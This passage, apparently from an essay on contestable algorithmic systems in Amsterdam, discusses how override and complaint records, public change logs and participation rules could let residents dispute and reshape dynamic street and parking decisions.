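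Most of the concepts would help one person understand or dispute one decision. Hardly any would help the city learn from many disputes, although the infographic on the table showed how to do this. The task may partly explain this, because participants had little time and worked on a case in which an individual receives a fine. Still, a city that only asks its designers for a contestable system will probably get a good appeal form but no way for appeals to change the rule, so it should require monitoring of appeals in the contract.

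Two concepts would give every citizen an annual assessment containing the data the city held on them and a provisional risk score. The designers wanted to prevent unpleasant surprises, but the system would score everyone. Alfrink and colleagues see such ideas as reflecting an image of AI as a "Sovereign", a benevolent overseer to which people hand over their coordination problems. They had hoped to encourage the image of an "Agonistic Arena", in which conflict between citizens and the state is legitimate and useful. No residents took part in the workshops, where they might have objected to being scored.

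The researchers advocate contestability and already knew some of the participants, and the study ended with sketches. The study is better evidence of what designers tend to overlook than of what would work on a street.

### Learning from override records

Using a system can lead to its redesign, as happened with Amsterdam's parking cameras. In *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, Alfrink (2024) reports that it became clear only after the city deployed the scan cars that some circumstances might justify an exemption. The city then added the inspector's check and the website for objections.

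Override records could reveal such problems sooner, but the raw counts can point to the wrong ones. Suppose that in one month 2,000 passers-by make 40 requests for a longer green at a crossing, while 100 wheelchair users make 15. The passers-by have made more than twice as many requests. The operator should compare rates instead:

request rate = requests / people who could have made one

The rate is 40 / 2,000, or 2%, for the passers-by and 15 / 100, or 15%, for the wheelchair users. The second group is small, so chance affects its rate more, but if each request came from a different person, the underlying rate is still likely between 8% and 22%. Something about the crossing is much worse for people in wheelchairs. The cause might be the green time or a steep kerb that takes several seconds to get down, and only a visit would show which.

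The calculation requires a count of everyone who used the crossing, not just those who made a request. Two people could do this count by hand in a week, without filming wheelchair users. The operator also has to know how many people made the requests. If one man made all 15, he may need a personal arrangement, while 15 people with the same difficulty need a different crossing.

A city could set the trigger for a review in advance. For example, it could require a review whenever at least ten people in a group have requested the same change and the group's request rate is at least five times the average. The wheelchair users, whose rate is 7.5 times that of the other passers-by, would pass this test. Without a fixed trigger, a busy traffic department can always decide that the numbers aren't high enough yet.

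Amsterdam's officials had reason to worry that richer residents complain more. Kontokosta and Hong, in a 2021 study that Geiser cites, found that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad street conditions, even though residents of richer neighbourhoods were highly satisfied with their streets. Suppose that lorries keep 50 households awake in a rich street and 100 in a poor one. If 60% of the affected households in the rich street complain and 20% in the poor street do, the city gets 30 complaints from the rich street and 20 from the poor one. If the city went by the number of complaints, it would help the rich street first, although half as many households are affected there.

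The records also omit anyone who has stopped crossing the street on foot. A woman who once got stuck halfway across and now takes a taxi makes no requests, and the observers who count pedestrians miss her too. The city would have to look for people like her elsewhere, for instance at the clinic across the road, and ask how they got there.

One designer in the workshops noticed another limitation of complaints. Holiday lets change a whole neighbourhood, replacing supermarkets with bike rentals, but the system considered only individual complaints about individual homes. Dynamic road rules could have the same kind of effect. If a street closes to cars every sunny afternoon for a year, a repair shop may slowly lose its customers, even though its owner would not press a button on any single afternoon.

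### A public record of complaints and changes

People who complain rarely find out whether it made any difference. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes rulebooks that the public can read, stable logs of changes and an impartial "second look" with published timelines. The review should be able to correct the rule as well as the outcome. In a parking case, for example, the reviewer could cancel a florist's fine and also tell inspectors to wait five minutes before fining any van.

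The Dutch Algorithm Register lists systems and gives an address for objections, but an entry could also connect the objections to what happened next. For the invented school crossing, it might read:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Version 4 begins. The green lasts at least 17 seconds. |
| 31 March | 15 of 100 wheelchair users have asked for more time. Review opened. |
| 14 April | The reviewer finds that the kerb costs wheelchair users about four seconds. |
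| 22 April | A bus company asks for a shorter green. Refused, because children would not have time to cross. |
| 2 May | Version 5 begins. The green lasts at least 21 seconds until workers lower the kerb. |

Recording the refusal is as useful as recording the change, because the bus company gets a reason it can dispute and the parents learn that somebody is trying to shorten the green. An entry like this reveals nothing about individuals if the groups are large enough. If only one wheelchair user lives nearby, the operator should combine that person's requests with other people's.

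Abiri's argument is about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that someone has the right to make the rules. Abiri argues that social media companies made it much easier for people to publish and organise, but still faced a crisis of trust because the public questioned why a few firms should control what people could see. People could resist a traffic system for the same reason, even if it cut every journey by a minute. The argument is theoretical. A log could also reduce trust if it revealed that the operator refused nearly everything, though residents would then at least be right to distrust the operator.

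### Who takes part and who gets outvoted

The most common complaint about participation is that the people who take part are unrepresentative. An Amsterdam official told Geiser that the city uses surveys and neighbourhood evenings, "but you likely see the usual suspects". The official thought there was no reliable way to fix this bias and that the city should allow for it when interpreting the results. A colleague was more hopeful about installations in public places, which can reach people who would never come to a meeting.

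Statistical weighting helps only a little. Suppose five of the 500 people who answer a survey use wheelchairs, but 2% of the neighbourhood does. The city can correct the percentage by counting each of the five twice, but it still has the experience of only five people. If none of them is also blind, the city can't use weighting to learn what a blind wheelchair user needs. For a crossing, it would be better to seek out the people with the most to lose, as the PedPal developers did, than to aim for a perfect cross-section of the city.

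Even a perfectly representative group could vote for something that seriously harms a few people, such as noise that keeps a baby awake. One of Geiser's interviewees imagined a large majority voting to turn the streets into a terrace after eight in the evening, while a few people had very strong reasons to object. If 90 households want the terrace and ten can't sleep because of it, another survey will only confirm those numbers. PVE is open to the same criticism when officials use it to find the most popular set of projects.

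The ground rules that the exhibition's visitors wanted are a partial answer. The city would first set minimum conditions, such as enough time to cross and a quiet hour after which no street party may continue, and the majority would then choose among the options that meet them. The ten households would have a better chance in a debate about these conditions, because the limit they are asking for would protect anybody in their position. Amsterdam's policy is that participation does not replace representative democracy and that, when interests fundamentally conflict, elected politicians should decide. The ten households could lobby those politicians, although politicians also have an electoral reason to side with the majority.

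The third criticism is that consultation changes nothing. Cardullo and Kitchin, whose 2019 work Geiser discusses, found that "citizen-centric" smart-city programmes mostly treated citizens as testers and consumers within limits the authorities had already set. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten made a similar point about research policy in 2013. Alfrink and colleagues summarise their argument as being that inclusion often becomes an end in itself, shaped by those in power.

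The record from Amsterdam supports a milder version of this charge. Residents' choices did enter the transport authority's methods, but it took years to get as far as a set of weights. Problems with the parking cameras did lead to human review, but the city corrected that procedure itself, and there is no sign that drivers helped design the change. Timing explains some of the difficulty. People have most influence at the start of a project, when little is fixed, but one official warned that the result may look nothing like what they contributed then. People who join later can say more precisely what is wrong, but it is more expensive to change.

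An operator can make empty consultation harder by committing in advance to how much influence people will have. Amsterdam's guidelines distinguish four levels of participation, in which people receive information, give advice, help create a policy or share in the decision. If the operator stated the level and listed the open questions in the meeting invitation, parents would know before attending whether they could discuss the 17 seconds or only the colour of the button.

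### Contesting the process itself

Geiser answers these problems with the part of the map that would let people contest the participation process itself, including who takes part and how much each voice counts. Amsterdam already expects to reassess long-running participation as people's views and needs change. Under Geiser's proposal, participants would do this reassessment themselves, choosing the values the process should serve and turning them into requirements for it, as the parents did for the crossing.

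A nurse who works evenings can never attend a meeting held on the first Monday of the month. She could dispute the rule in force on a given night through an ordinary appeal, and she could have disputed the policy at the meeting, but her complaint is about when the meeting is held. If the process were contestable, the organisers would have to hold another session before the requirements became final or give her a reason for refusing. Requirements for the process can be as measurable as those for a traffic light. For example, if a quarter of the neighbourhood works evenings or nights, at least a quarter of participants might have to be people who do.

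This addresses the complaint that participants are unrepresentative, and it gives people a way to challenge a consultation whose results are ignored. It does less for minorities. If the participants decide by majority how much weight each person's view gets, the ten sleepless households can lose that decision and then the one about the terrace. They would need someone outside the group to appeal to, such as the city council or an ombudsman.

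The proposal also raises the question of who designs the design process. In theory that question could repeat forever, so in practice the council would have to set the first version and a date to review it. No city has tried the proposal on a dynamic street.

Another risk is that contesting the process takes time, which excluded people lack. The nurse can't come to a meeting to discuss meeting times, so objecting would have to take her no more than a phone call. The sign on the leisure street could list a phone number next to the meeting date for anyone who can't come.
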